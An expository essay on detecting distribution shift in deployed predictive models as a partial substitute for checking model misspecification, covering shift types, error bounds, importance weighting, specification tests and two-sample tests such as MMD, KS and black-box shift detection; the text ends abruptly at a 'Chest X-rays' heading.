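# Monitoring for distribution shift as a substitute for detecting model misspecification

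## Validation, proxies and the kinds of distribution shift

A predictive model is a rule that turns an input, such as an email, a scan or a loan application, into a guess about an outcome. Developers fit the rule to past examples and test it on others before release. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used in that test and the data the model receives afterwards. Monitoring for shift means comparing the two while the model is in use and raising an alarm when they diverge.

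People usually monitor for distribution shift to decide when to retrain a model. A more ambitious use is to compensate for not knowing whether the model is right. Many models have the wrong form or use a measurable proxy for what people want, and tests on the original data often fail to show it. If nobody can establish that a model is correct everywhere, it may be enough to know the conditions where it has worked and to detect when it is being used outside them.

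### What a validation score guarantees

The validation distribution, P, is the distribution of inputs x and outcomes y on which developers measure the model's error before release. Developers collect labelled examples, which are inputs paired with their outcomes. They fit the model on some of these examples by choosing the rule with the smallest average loss from a family of candidates. The loss scores each prediction; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. They then measure the error on the examples they held out. After release, inputs and outcomes come from the deployment distribution, Q.

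Held-out estimates are accurate if new cases come independently from the same distribution as the old ones, as Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of 10,000 held-out examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities is likely to stray from its expected value, then puts the true error rate under P below 6.2 percent with 95 percent confidence. The calculation does not require the model to be correct, so a crude rule of thumb and a faithful account of the mechanism get the same guarantee if they make the same number of mistakes. This guarantee applies only to cases drawn from P.

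A score can therefore be accurate but useless. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy men was hard to get, so the company asked university students to donate. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or alcohol consumption, and it would have passed any test on held-out samples from the same collection. Among real patients, the sick and the healthy were unlikely to differ so clearly in these ways.

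### Wrong form and wrong target

A model is misspecified when no member of the fitted family matches the true relation between input and outcome. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) describes the usual case, in which the model is too simple to express the function it should learn, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. The line may predict well where it runs close to the curve, but it may be far from the curve elsewhere, so a change in inputs puts a misspecified model's predictions more at risk than a correct model's.

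Target misspecification is a different fault, in which the label or reward used for training and scoring differs from what people care about. For example, a news site may want well-informed readers but train its recommender on clicks, because clicks are plentiful and nobody records what readers learn. Clicks are then a proxy, a measurable label, score or reward that stands in for the true goal. A quiz given to a sample of readers could serve as a gold measure, which is harder to collect but measures the true goal independently of the proxy.

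A model can have the wrong target without having the wrong form, and vice versa. A recommender might capture the relation between articles and clicks exactly and still leave its readers worse informed, while a straight-line model of quiz results would have the right target and the wrong form. The validation score includes the errors a misspecified model makes under P, so it reflects some of the harm from misspecification. It reflects none of the harm from a wrong target, because the same proxy supplies the labels for both training and validation.

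Statisticians can use a specification test to check whether the data contradict a model's form, for instance by looking for a pattern in the gaps between predictions and outcomes. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the form is right, because a finite sample is compatible with many wrong forms and a test designed for one kind of departure can miss another. The test also can't show whether the recorded outcomes are the right ones to record, or whether the form is right for inputs missing from the sample. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, warns that good performance in the absence of shift does not imply that a model is valid under shift. Monitoring offers a way around part of this problem. The validation score holds for P whatever the model's form, so an operator who could tell that Q still equals P would not need to know whether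 the form was right.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Whether anyone could tell depends on what has changed. A joint distribution of inputs and outcomes splits into two factors, the distribution of the inputs and the distribution of the outcome given the input:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x)

Q splits in the same way. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(x) differs from P(x), but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Storkey's example is a model that uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how common each habit is, but a person with given habits runs the same risk as before.

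Label shift is easier to describe by factoring the joint distribution the other way, as P(y) · P(x | y). The frequency of each outcome changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. In flu season, for example, more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates it with the names for soft drinks, which vary by region in the United States. A translation system therefore needs different words for the same drink in different parts of the country.

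These categories overlap. Suppose fever accompanies 80 percent of flu cases and 10 percent of other complaints. If one patient in ten has flu, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.47. If flu rises to three in ten, the probability becomes 0.77. The share of patients with fever also rises, from 17 to 31 percent, even though fever is as common as before in flu and in other complaints. Label shift here changes the inputs and also causes concept shift. Some authors avoid the overlap by defining concept shift more narrowly. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), for example, reserves the term for cases where the distribution of inputs stays the same. The wider usage, which counts any change in P(y | x), suits monitoring better, because such a change can make a model fail whether or not the inputs also change. In the literature on data streams, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer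 (2023) report in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* that a change in P(x) is commonly called virtual drift and a change in P(y | x) real drift.

Pure covariate shift and pure label shift may be rare in practice. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so the assumptions of both kinds of shift fail.

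Covariate shift is also not well defined for inputs that cannot occur under P, because it requires the relation of outcome to input to be the same under P and Q, and P contains no such relation for those inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. If the validation data could not have included night images, they place no constraint on the outcomes for those images. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can take any value when Q puts weight on inputs that P excludes. They repair the definition by pairing each new input with nearby old ones and comparing outcomes across the pairs. Estimating their version still requires labelled data from both P and Q, so without labels we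 can only assume that nothing but the inputs has changed.

### How far error can move

To say how much a shift could cost, one needs a measure of its size. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Suppose 20 percent of the messages in a mailbox were spam at validation and 30 percent are spam now. With only two outcomes, the distance is the difference between the two spam rates, 0.1.

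The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how fast evidence of the change builds up:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(z) · ln( Q(z) / P(z) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes z. Each term is the log of the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probability. For the mailbox, the divergence is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8), or about 0.028. A hundred messages therefore yield 2.8 units of evidence on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 17 to 1 in favour of the new spam rate over the old. If spam had risen only from 20 to 21 percent, it would take about 9,000 messages to get the same amount of evidence. The divergence is not symmetric in P and Q, and it is infinite if Q allows an outcome that P rules out.

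Total variation gives a simple limit on the damage. For any fixed model f,

error under Q ≤ error under P + TV(P, Q)

where the distance is between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes. The proof takes one step. "The model is wrong" is an event, the set of all pairs (x, y) for which f(x) differs from y. No event can differ in probability between P and Q by more than the total variation distance, so this one cannot either. If the model erred on 5 percent of cases at validation and the joint distribution has moved by 0.1, it now errs on at most 15 percent.

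Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, explain that the limit is pessimistic because it allows for the worst case, in which the model's mistakes lie exactly where Q has gained probability. The limit is also hard to use as an alarm because finite samples do not give accurate estimates of this distance for arbitrary distributions (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009, *A theory of learning from different domains*).

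A monitor that sees only inputs has a worse problem, because the limit depends on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Any event that concerns inputs alone is also an event in the joint distribution, so the distance between the input distributions can never exceed the joint distance. The two are equal if only covariate shift has occurred, but otherwise the input distance can be much smaller. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes an extreme case in which every cat suddenly becomes a dog and every dog a cat, while the same pictures keep arriving. The input distance is zero, so no test on the pictures could detect the change, yet the joint distance is 1 and a classifier that was wrong 5 percent of the time is now wrong 95 percent of the time.

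Ben-David and colleagues make the division explicit in another version of the bound, where the error under Q is at most the sum of the error under P, a distance between the input distributions, and the average disagreement between the old and new labelling rules. They expect the disagreement to be small in practice and concentrate on the distance, which is reasonable for someone moving a spam filter from one user to another. An operator who relies on input monitoring for safety also assumes that the disagreement is small, but cannot check this from the inputs.

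### Benign and harmful shift

If the joint distribution has not changed since validation, the model performs no better or worse than it did then. A model that was wrong 30 percent of the time is still wrong 30 percent of the time. A recommender validated on clicks still gets clicks, but nobody measured its effect on readers.

A shift in the joint distribution, however, does not always harm the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful or benign, and that it matters much less whether it is a covariate or label shift. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's expected loss above its validation level by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and benign otherwise. In one of their examples, two classes of points form round clouds in the plane, with centres four standard deviations apart, and the share of one class drops from 70 to 30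 percent. This moves the joint distribution by 0.4 and the input distribution by 0.38, which a modest sample would reveal. Yet a rule that divides the plane halfway between the clouds errs on 2.3 percent of each class, so its overall error is 2.3 percent both before and after the shift, although the bound would have allowed 42 percent. Hinder and colleagues reach a similar view from studying data streams, and call the connection between a model's loss and real drift "rather vague" and dependent on the class of model.

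The definition of harmful shift needs amending when the recorded labels are a proxy for the true goal. Podkopaev and Ramdas let the user choose the loss, but it has to be computed from those labels. If the labels are a poor proxy, a shift can increase error on the true goal without changing the measured loss. Harm should therefore mean a rise in error on the true goal, which can be detected only with a gold measure or a proxy that still tracks the goal.

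Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, judge a monitor by two quantities. The first is the probability that it ever raises an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred, which they keep below a chosen limit for the whole time the monitor runs. The second is the average time it takes to raise an alarm after a harmful shift. A monitor can do well on either one alone by never raising an alarm or by always raising one. By this standard, an input monitor gives a false alarm when it correctly reports the change in the two clouds, and misses a harmful shift when it stays quiet while cats become dogs. But outcomes often arrive late or are too expensive to collect, while inputs come with every request, so operators often have only the inputs to monitor. The question is then which failures an input monitor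 can detect, how soon, and with what rate of false alarms.

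## Why changed inputs matter most to a misspecified model

How much a pure covariate shift harms a model depends largely on whether the model's form was right. A correct model describes the relation of outcome to input everywhere, so it remains correct when the inputs change. A misspecified model only approximates that relation, and the best approximation for the inputs on which developers fitted it may not be the best for a different mix. Monitoring the inputs is therefore a plausible substitute for checking the form.

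### A line fitted to a curve

Take a true relation y = x², with no noise, and developers who can fit only straight lines. At validation the inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1. The slope of the best line is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x, which is (1/12)/(1/12) = 1. The line also has to pass through the average input, 1/2, and the average outcome, 1/3. It is therefore

y = x − 1/6

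The line misses the curve by at most 1/6 in the range, and its mean squared error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. It accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the outcomes, and most developers would be happy to release it.

Now suppose the inputs fall evenly between 1 and 2 instead. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the outcome is 4. The mean squared error over the new range is 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times the validation error, even though the relation between input and outcome has not changed. The best line for the new range is y = 3x − 13/6, and its error there is 1/180, the same as the original line's error on the old range.

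Developers who had fitted a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², to data from either [0, 1] or [1, 2] would have found a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, so their model would have had no error on either range.

### Importance weighting

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gave the general result for maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. This amounts to minimising the average log loss, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to its outcome.

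If the model is correct, the true parameters have the lowest expected loss at every input. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024) gives a short proof: the extra loss from any other parameters is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. Parameters that are best at every input are also best on average for any mix of inputs, so the best parameters under P are also the best under Q. If the model is misspecified, usually no parameters are best at every input. The line that fits well near 0.1 fits badly near 0.9, and the mix of inputs determines which errors count more.

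Developers can correct for a new mix without collecting new labels. The importance weight of an input is the ratio of its new density to its old one:

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

Multiplying each old example's loss by its weight turns an average under P into an average under Q, because

Σ q(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · loss(x)

where loss(x) is the expected loss at input x, which covariate shift leaves alone. A model that minimises the weighted loss on old data is therefore aiming at the best fit for the new inputs. Shimodaira showed that with large samples this weight is the optimal one for a misspecified model, and that equal weights are optimal for a correct one.

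Suppose the inputs in the example stay between 0 and 1 but bunch towards the upper end, with density 2x. The weight is then also 2x, and the weighted fit is y = 1.2x − 0.3. Its mean squared error on the new inputs is 1/300, which is 40 percent lower than the old line's error of 1/180 on the same inputs.

Weighting also makes the fit noisier, because the fit then depends more heavily on fewer examples. If the outcomes had noise with a standard deviation of 1, the unweighted line would predict better on average until the sample reached about 180 examples. Shimodaira found that weights between equal and full work best for moderate samples. A common way to get such weights is to raise the full weights to a power between 0, which gives equal weights, and 1, which gives the full correction. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on things the developer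 does not know, including the noise level, the severity of the shift and the degree of misspecification. Another recent proposal is to compute the weights from a summary of each input. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this gives a lower error on the new inputs, even for a misspecified predictor.

Estimating the weights requires no labels. *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues, 2008) estimates the density ratio from two sets of unlabelled inputs, one old and one new. Its method chooses weights that bring the reweighted old inputs as close as possible to the new ones in KL divergence. This avoids estimating each density separately, which is harder. An operator who monitors inputs already collects the data this method requires.

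### Misspecification as dependence on the inputs

In *Models as Approximations*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) turn Shimodaira's contrast into a definition. They call a fitted quantity well specified if, for a given relation of outcome to input, it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. The slope of the best-fitting line meets this condition exactly when the average outcome is a linear function of the input. If y = x² and the inputs are spread evenly between a and b, the slope is a + b, so it depends entirely on where the inputs lie.

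The definition covers any quantity computed from data, including a plain average. An average outcome is well specified only if the expected outcome is the same at every input, which is rare. In *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026) analyze a survey of 4,364 married women recruited on Twitter, 46 percent of whom had kept their surnames. Adjusting the sample to match the US population by age, education, state and decade of marriage lowers the figure to 29 or 26 percent, depending on the method.

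A model's error rate is also an average over inputs, so it can change even when the model is correct. Suppose half the patients at validation are clear cases, on which a correct diagnostic model errs 1 percent of the time, and half are borderline cases, on which it errs 30 percent of the time because the recorded symptoms do not settle the diagnosis. The overall error rate is 15.5 percent. If borderline cases rise to nine in ten, it becomes 27.1 percent. Retraining would not help, since no rule based on the same symptoms could do better, but patients would get less accurate diagnoses than the validation score led users to expect.

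### Testing a model by reweighting its data

The definition leads to a test. Reweighting examples by a function of their inputs changes the input distribution but not P(y | x), so a well-specified model should give the same estimate, apart from noise, under any such weights. *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (White, 1980) tests linear regression this way, by comparing weighted with unweighted least squares. On the parabola, weighting by 2x moves the slope from 1 to 1.2, a gap that no straight-line relation would produce in a large sample.

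In a small sample noise could produce it, so the test needs a yardstick. Hausman (1978), in *Specification Tests in Econometrics*, supplied one for a whole family of tests, each of which compares two estimates that converge to the same value if the model is right and to different values if it is wrong. One of the two must be efficient, which means that no comparable estimate has a smaller variance when the model is right. The efficient estimate is then uncorrelated with the difference between the two. If it were correlated, some blend of the estimates would have a smaller variance still, which contradicts efficiency. It follows that

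variance of the difference = variance of the other estimate − variance of the efficient one

For a correct straight-line model with noise of standard deviation 1 and n examples, the unweighted slope has variance 12/n and the weighted slope 19.2/n, so their difference has variance 7.2/n. With 1,000 examples, the gap of 0.2 on the parabola is about 2.4 standard errors, and a test at the 5 percent level would still miss it about a third of the time. With 100 examples, the test would miss it nearly nine times in ten, which is one reason why passing a specification test is weak evidence that a model is correct.

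Buja and colleagues extend the comparison from two sets of weights to a series. Fogliato, Shrotriya and Kuchibhotla (2021) describe the procedure in *maars*, and their software carries it out. The analyst picks one input variable and a grid of its values, such as its deciles, refits the model at each value with bell-shaped weights that favour nearby examples, and plots how the coefficients change along the grid. Repeating the procedure on resampled data shows how much of the change in the coefficients could be noise.

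Both groups apply it to a regression of homeless counts in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on household income, the share of minority residents and the shares of several types of land. The coefficient on the minority share is negative where that share is low and positive where it is high, so the single coefficient from the ordinary regression describes neither kind of tract. When Fogliato and colleagues reweight by the share of vacant lots, the coefficient on vacant lots is far larger than the ordinary estimate. The coefficient on industrial land varies the least.

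An estimate that moves when the data are reweighted is evidence that the model is misspecified, but a steady estimate does not prove that the model is correctly specified, since other weights might have moved it. Buja and colleagues regard misspecification as nearly universal, so they care more about what kind a model has than whether it has any. Knowing the kind is also more useful for monitoring. If the Los Angeles regression were in use, a change in the minority share of the tracts would be a better reason for an alarm than a similar change in industrial land.

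### Beyond the data

Reweighting can only change how much each input already in the data counts. The best-fitting line for the parabola has slope 0.5 on the lower half of [0, 1] and slope 1.5 on the upper half. An analyst who saw this difference would know that the relation curves upwards within the range, and might guess that it continues to do so beyond it.

The parabola might not continue past 1. Suppose the outcome follows y = x² up to 1 and y = x after that. Data from [0, 1] would look the same as before, and so would every reweighted slope, so no test on the original data could distinguish the two cases, even with unlimited data. But on [1, 2] the fitted line x − 1/6 would have a mean squared error of 1/36, or about 0.028, compared with 1.34 if the parabola continued.

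Importance weighting also fails here. Between 1 and 2, the old density is zero, so the weight q(x)/p(x) is infinite. Every old example gets a weight of zero, so the weighted loss is zero for every line and can't be used to choose among them. Feng and Tian call the infinite-ratio case "not fixable in general". The problem also occurs in milder forms. Giordano and colleagues point out that a convenience sample may contain few or no members of large groups in the population, which makes it hard to justify assuming that the old inputs cover the new ones.

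Monitoring has an advantage over specification testing here, because a monitor can detect that inputs above 1 have started to arrive without any information about how the curve continues. But it would raise the same alarm in both worlds, even though the error has risen to 0.028 in one and 1.34 in the other.

### Flexible models and scarce data

If misspecification makes covariate shift dangerous, developers could try to avoid the danger by fitting models flexible enough to include the truth. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the strongest theoretical support for this approach. It proves that, for a large set of problems in which a parametric model has the right form, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data is minimax optimal up to a constant factor. This means that no other method, including importance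 weighting, has a much smaller worst-case error on the new inputs. The result holds even when the density ratio is unbounded. Ge and colleagues argue that it is increasingly relevant because today's large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified.

The best achievable error can still be large. In their result it is proportional to

Tr( I_T · I_S⁻¹ ) / n

Here n is the number of old examples, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the old and new inputs. I_S describes how precisely the old data determine each parameter, and I_T describes how much a mistake in each parameter worsens predictions on the new inputs. The trace, Tr, adds up the resulting errors. In linear regression, once the average input has moved far enough, the bound grows with the square of that distance.

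The formula is easy to apply to the parabola. Suppose the outcomes have noise of standard deviation 1 and developers fit three models to 1,000 examples from [0, 1]. The quadratic has exactly the right form. The cubic also includes the truth, but it has one term too many. The expected squared errors, of which the noise alone contributes 1, are approximately:

| Model fitted on [0, 1] | Error on new cases from [0, 1] | Error on cases from [1, 2] |
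|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.008 | 2.35 |
| Quadratic | 1.003 | 1.26 |
| Cubic | 1.004 | 6.9 |

A validation set of ordinary size could not distinguish the three models. On the new range, the quadratic beats the line as expected, but the cubic does far worse than the line even though the cubic, unlike the line, has the correct form. The data on [0, 1] barely constrain the cubic term, and small errors in it grow quickly outside that range. Sugiyama and colleagues warn more generally that very complex models have a huge variance, so in practice one has to choose a model of intermediate complexity. They were replying to critics who thought that a sufficiently complex model made importance weighting unnecessary.

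More data would reduce one kind of failure but not the other. With a million examples from [0, 1], the cubic's error on [1, 2] would fall to about 1.006, almost all of it noise, while the line's error would stay near 2.34. An operator who sees only inputs cannot tell which kind of failure is occurring, but this hardly matters for raising an alarm, because both appear when inputs leave the region where the data were plentiful.

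Flexible models can also be misspecified. Kernel ridge regression fits functions of no fixed form and penalises complicated ones, but it can be misspecified, for instance when the functions it can fit are all smooth and the true relation has a jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) proved in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that in such cases the ordinary fit converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, while the importance-weighted fit converges to the best approximation for the new inputs. Shimodaira's contrast therefore also holds for models with no fixed set of parameters.

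The same analysis helps explain why some experiments with neural networks found little need for weighting. More capacity brings a model closer to the truth, so there is less misspecification for a shift to expose. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite an experiment by Byrd and Lipton in which weighting affected a deep network early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the two classes. For large models, the danger from covariate shift probably comes more from regions where the training data were thin than from the form of the model.

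These results all concern the relation between inputs and recorded outcomes. A model with the right form but the wrong target, such as one that predicts clicks perfectly when clicks are not the real goal, would therefore pass every reweighting test.

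## Two-sample tests on batches of inputs

To check whether deployment inputs still come from the validation distribution, an operator can compare a batch of them with inputs kept from validation. A two-sample test computes one number that tends to grow with the difference between the two sets, then checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced a number that large. If not, the operator concludes that the inputs have shifted.

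### The procedure

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, set out a procedure that several later studies follow:

1. Set aside a reference sample of validation inputs. Training inputs are a poor reference, because a model's outputs on them are usually more confident than on new inputs and a test could register that difference as a shift.
2. Collect a batch of deployment inputs, such as the last 1,000 requests. This requires no labels.
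3. Reduce each input to a few numbers. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, which Rabanser and colleagues cut to 32 or fewer.
4. Compute a test statistic that measures how far apart the two reduced samples are.
5. Find the threshold that the statistic would exceed only rarely, usually 5 percent of the time, if both samples came from the same distribution.
6. Raise an alarm if the statistic exceeds the threshold.

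An operator who tests a new batch every day at the 5 percent level should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Most of the choices concern how to reduce the dimension of the inputs and which statistic to compute.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two samples by the similarity of their points. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of any two inputs. Rabanser and colleagues use

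k(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / σ )

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. They set σ, which controls how fast it falls, to the median distance between points in the two samples combined. For m reference inputs x and n deployment inputs y, the estimate is

MMD² = 1/(m(m−1)) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the pairs that match an input with itself. The three terms are the average similarity within the reference sample, the average similarity within the batch, and twice the average similarity between them. If both samples come from the same distribution, inputs from different samples are as alike as inputs from the same one, and the terms cancel on average. The name comes from an equivalent definition, in which the MMD is the largest gap between the average of a function under P and its average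 under Q, over a large class of smooth functions.

With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Given enough data, the test can therefore detect any change in the reduced inputs, including changes in spread or correlation that leave every average unchanged. But small changes produce very small MMD values. For a single normally distributed input with a standard deviation of 1 and σ = 1, shifting the mean by 1 gives an MMD² of 0.16, and shifting it by 0.1 gives 0.0018.

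To find out which values chance would produce, the operator runs a permutation test. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, for example, took 200 reference images and 200 new ones, pooled them, and dealt them at random into two groups of 200. They did this 999 times and recomputed a fast approximation to the MMD each time. If b of the reshuffled values are at least as large as the original, the p-value is

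p = (1 + b) / (1 + 999)

and a value of 0.05 or less raises an alarm. The method makes no assumption about the shape of either distribution, but it is expensive, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests only on batches of up to 1,000.

### Classifiers and single features

An operator can also train a classifier to tell reference inputs from deployment inputs. The operator splits both samples in half, trains the classifier on one half of each, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If there has been no shift, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy should be close to 50 percent. The operator uses a binomial test to check whether the accuracy is too far from 50 percent to be luck. With 1,000 held-out inputs, an accuracy of about 53.1 percent would trigger an alarm at the 5 percent level.

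This classifier also helps with diagnosis, because the operator can look at the inputs it most confidently assigns to the new batch. Its main drawbacks are that half the data goes into training and each new batch requires a new classifier.

The simplest method is to test each feature separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic for one feature is

D = max over z of |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|

where F_P(z) is the share of the reference sample with a value of z or less, and F_Q(z) is the same share for the batch. With K features there are K chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance at or below 5 percent by raising an alarm only if the smallest of the K p-values is below 0.05/K. Because each test looks at one feature alone, this method misses a change in how the features relate to one another. If two features rise and fall together at validation but vary independently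 afterwards, each can keep exactly the same distribution.

### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection (BBSD), which Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed for label shift, uses the model itself for dimensionality reduction, comparing its predictions on the two samples instead of the inputs. One version uses a chi-squared test to compare how often the model predicts each class. Another applies a KS test to the predicted probability of each class, with a Bonferroni correction.

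If a model diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever, its diagnoses would rise from 17 to 31 percent of patients in the earlier example, where flu rises from one patient in ten to three in ten. The operator could see this change without knowing who really had flu. This works for any label shift if the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for each true class, is invertible. Different mixes of true classes then always produce different mixes of predictions.

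Shift is harder to detect from the outputs of an inaccurate model. If the model diagnosed flu in 50 percent of patients with flu and 40 percent of patients with other complaints, the same rise in flu would increase the share of patients it diagnosed with flu only from 41 to 43 percent.

BBSD also can't detect a change in a feature the model doesn't use. This prevents false alarms when the feature is irrelevant to the outcome, but a misspecified model may leave out a feature that matters. If a hospital's model doesn't use vaccination status and vaccinated patients become common, the distribution of its predictions may stay the same while more of them are wrong.

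### Which tests detect most

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on two standard image collections with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered only the test images. They added random noise to some and rotated, moved or enlarged others. They also removed images of one class and made adversarial images, which contain slight changes chosen to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected (10, 50 or 100 percent), and tested batches of 10 to 10,000 images at the 5 percent significance level.

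The share of simulated shifts that each method detected, averaged over both collections, was:

| Reduction and test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities, KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier between samples, binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Model's predicted classes, chi-squared | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 43% | 61% | not run |
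| Raw pixels, MMD | 28% | 55% | not run |

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input; the untrained one has random weights. BBSD with class probabilities did best overall, even though its inventors designed it for label shift and most of the shifts tested were of other kinds. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as the joint kernel tests despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

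The averages combine shifts with very different detection rates. With 10,000 images, the best method caught strong noise every time but faint noise only 10 percent of the time. It caught the removal of images from one class in 40 percent of trials with 1,000 images and 70 percent with 10,000. Some of these removals were tiny. Taking out a tenth of one of ten equal classes lowers that class's share only from 10 to 9.1 percent. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 54 percent when 10 percent of the images in a batch had changed and 84 percent when all had changed.

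Some of the alarms were correct but of no practical importance. In a test on COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects on a turntable, one half of the rotation served as the reference and the other half as the new batch. The tests detected the difference, but the object classifier was no less accurate on the new angles. The tests even raised an alarm on MNIST's original division into training and test images, which researchers had long treated as random. The classifier trained to tell the two samples apart picked out the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images. A KS test on the sixes alone gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the difference did not measurably harm the model's performance.

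BBSD's lead carried over only partly to tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, ran a similar comparison on 21 such datasets, with random forests as the models. KS tests on the raw features and classifiers trained to tell the two samples apart were among the best single methods, and BBSD lost power when the underlying model was poor, as the flu example suggests. The most accurate detector overall combined BBSD with feature tests.

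They also found the Bonferroni correction needlessly strict when tests overlap. A model with two classes outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, so the two KS tests are the same test, and the correction halves the false-alarm rate to 2.5 percent and reduces power. To fix this, they split the reference data at random 100 times, run the whole procedure on each split, and set the threshold so that 5 percent of these comparisons would raise an alarm.

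### How many inputs a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when there is a shift. Power is easiest to calculate for one feature whose average moves by δ standard deviations. For a two-sided test at level α that misses the shift with probability β, each sample needs about

n = 2 · (z_{α/2} + z_β)² / δ²

inputs, where z_q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability q. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a 5 percent level and 80 percent power, this is 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.01, or about 1,570 inputs per sample. With only 100 per sample, the test would detect the shift 11 percent of the time.

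Missing a shift of this size can matter. Two normal distributions whose means differ by 0.1 standard deviations have a total variation distance of 0.04, so the bound given earlier allows a model's error to rise from 5 to 9 percent even if the relation between input and outcome has not changed.

Testing more features increases the required sample size, but slowly. With 1,000 features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each test to 0.00005, which raises the first z-value from 1.96 to about 4.06. Detecting the same shift in one of the features then takes about 4,800 inputs per sample.

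A joint test can need far more inputs. Suppose the 1,000 features are independent, only one has shifted, and the test measures the squared distance between the two samples' average vectors. The 999 unchanged features add random noise to that distance, so detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the remaining feature would take about 23,000 inputs per sample. The joint test does better if all 1,000 features shift by 0.1 standard deviations. It then needs about 24 inputs per sample, and the Bonferroni procedure would detect the shift only about one time in ten with that many.

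General tests such as the MMD with the kernel above are sensitive to changes in spread, shape and dependence as well as in averages. The number of possible changes grows quickly with dimension, and a limited sample can't provide good evidence about all of them. Rabanser and colleagues cite earlier proofs that kernel tests lose power in high dimensions, and in their own experiments the MMD detected more after a reduction than on raw pixels. However, a reduction helps only with changes it preserves. Many inputs map to the same reduced values, so some shifts disappear, though Rabanser and colleagues guess that this is very unlikely unless somebody designs the shift to be invisible.

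Very large samples create the opposite problem. With a million inputs in each sample, a test on one feature has 80 percent power against a shift of 0.004 standard deviations, which for adult height is about 0.3 millimetres. Real populations usually shift by more than this from one month to the next, so a busy service that tests all its traffic will get an alarm almost every time. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which becomes overwhelming with enough data even when the difference is trivial. An operator with heavy traffic would do better to set the threshold on the size of the shift rather than on the p-value.

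### Chest X-rays

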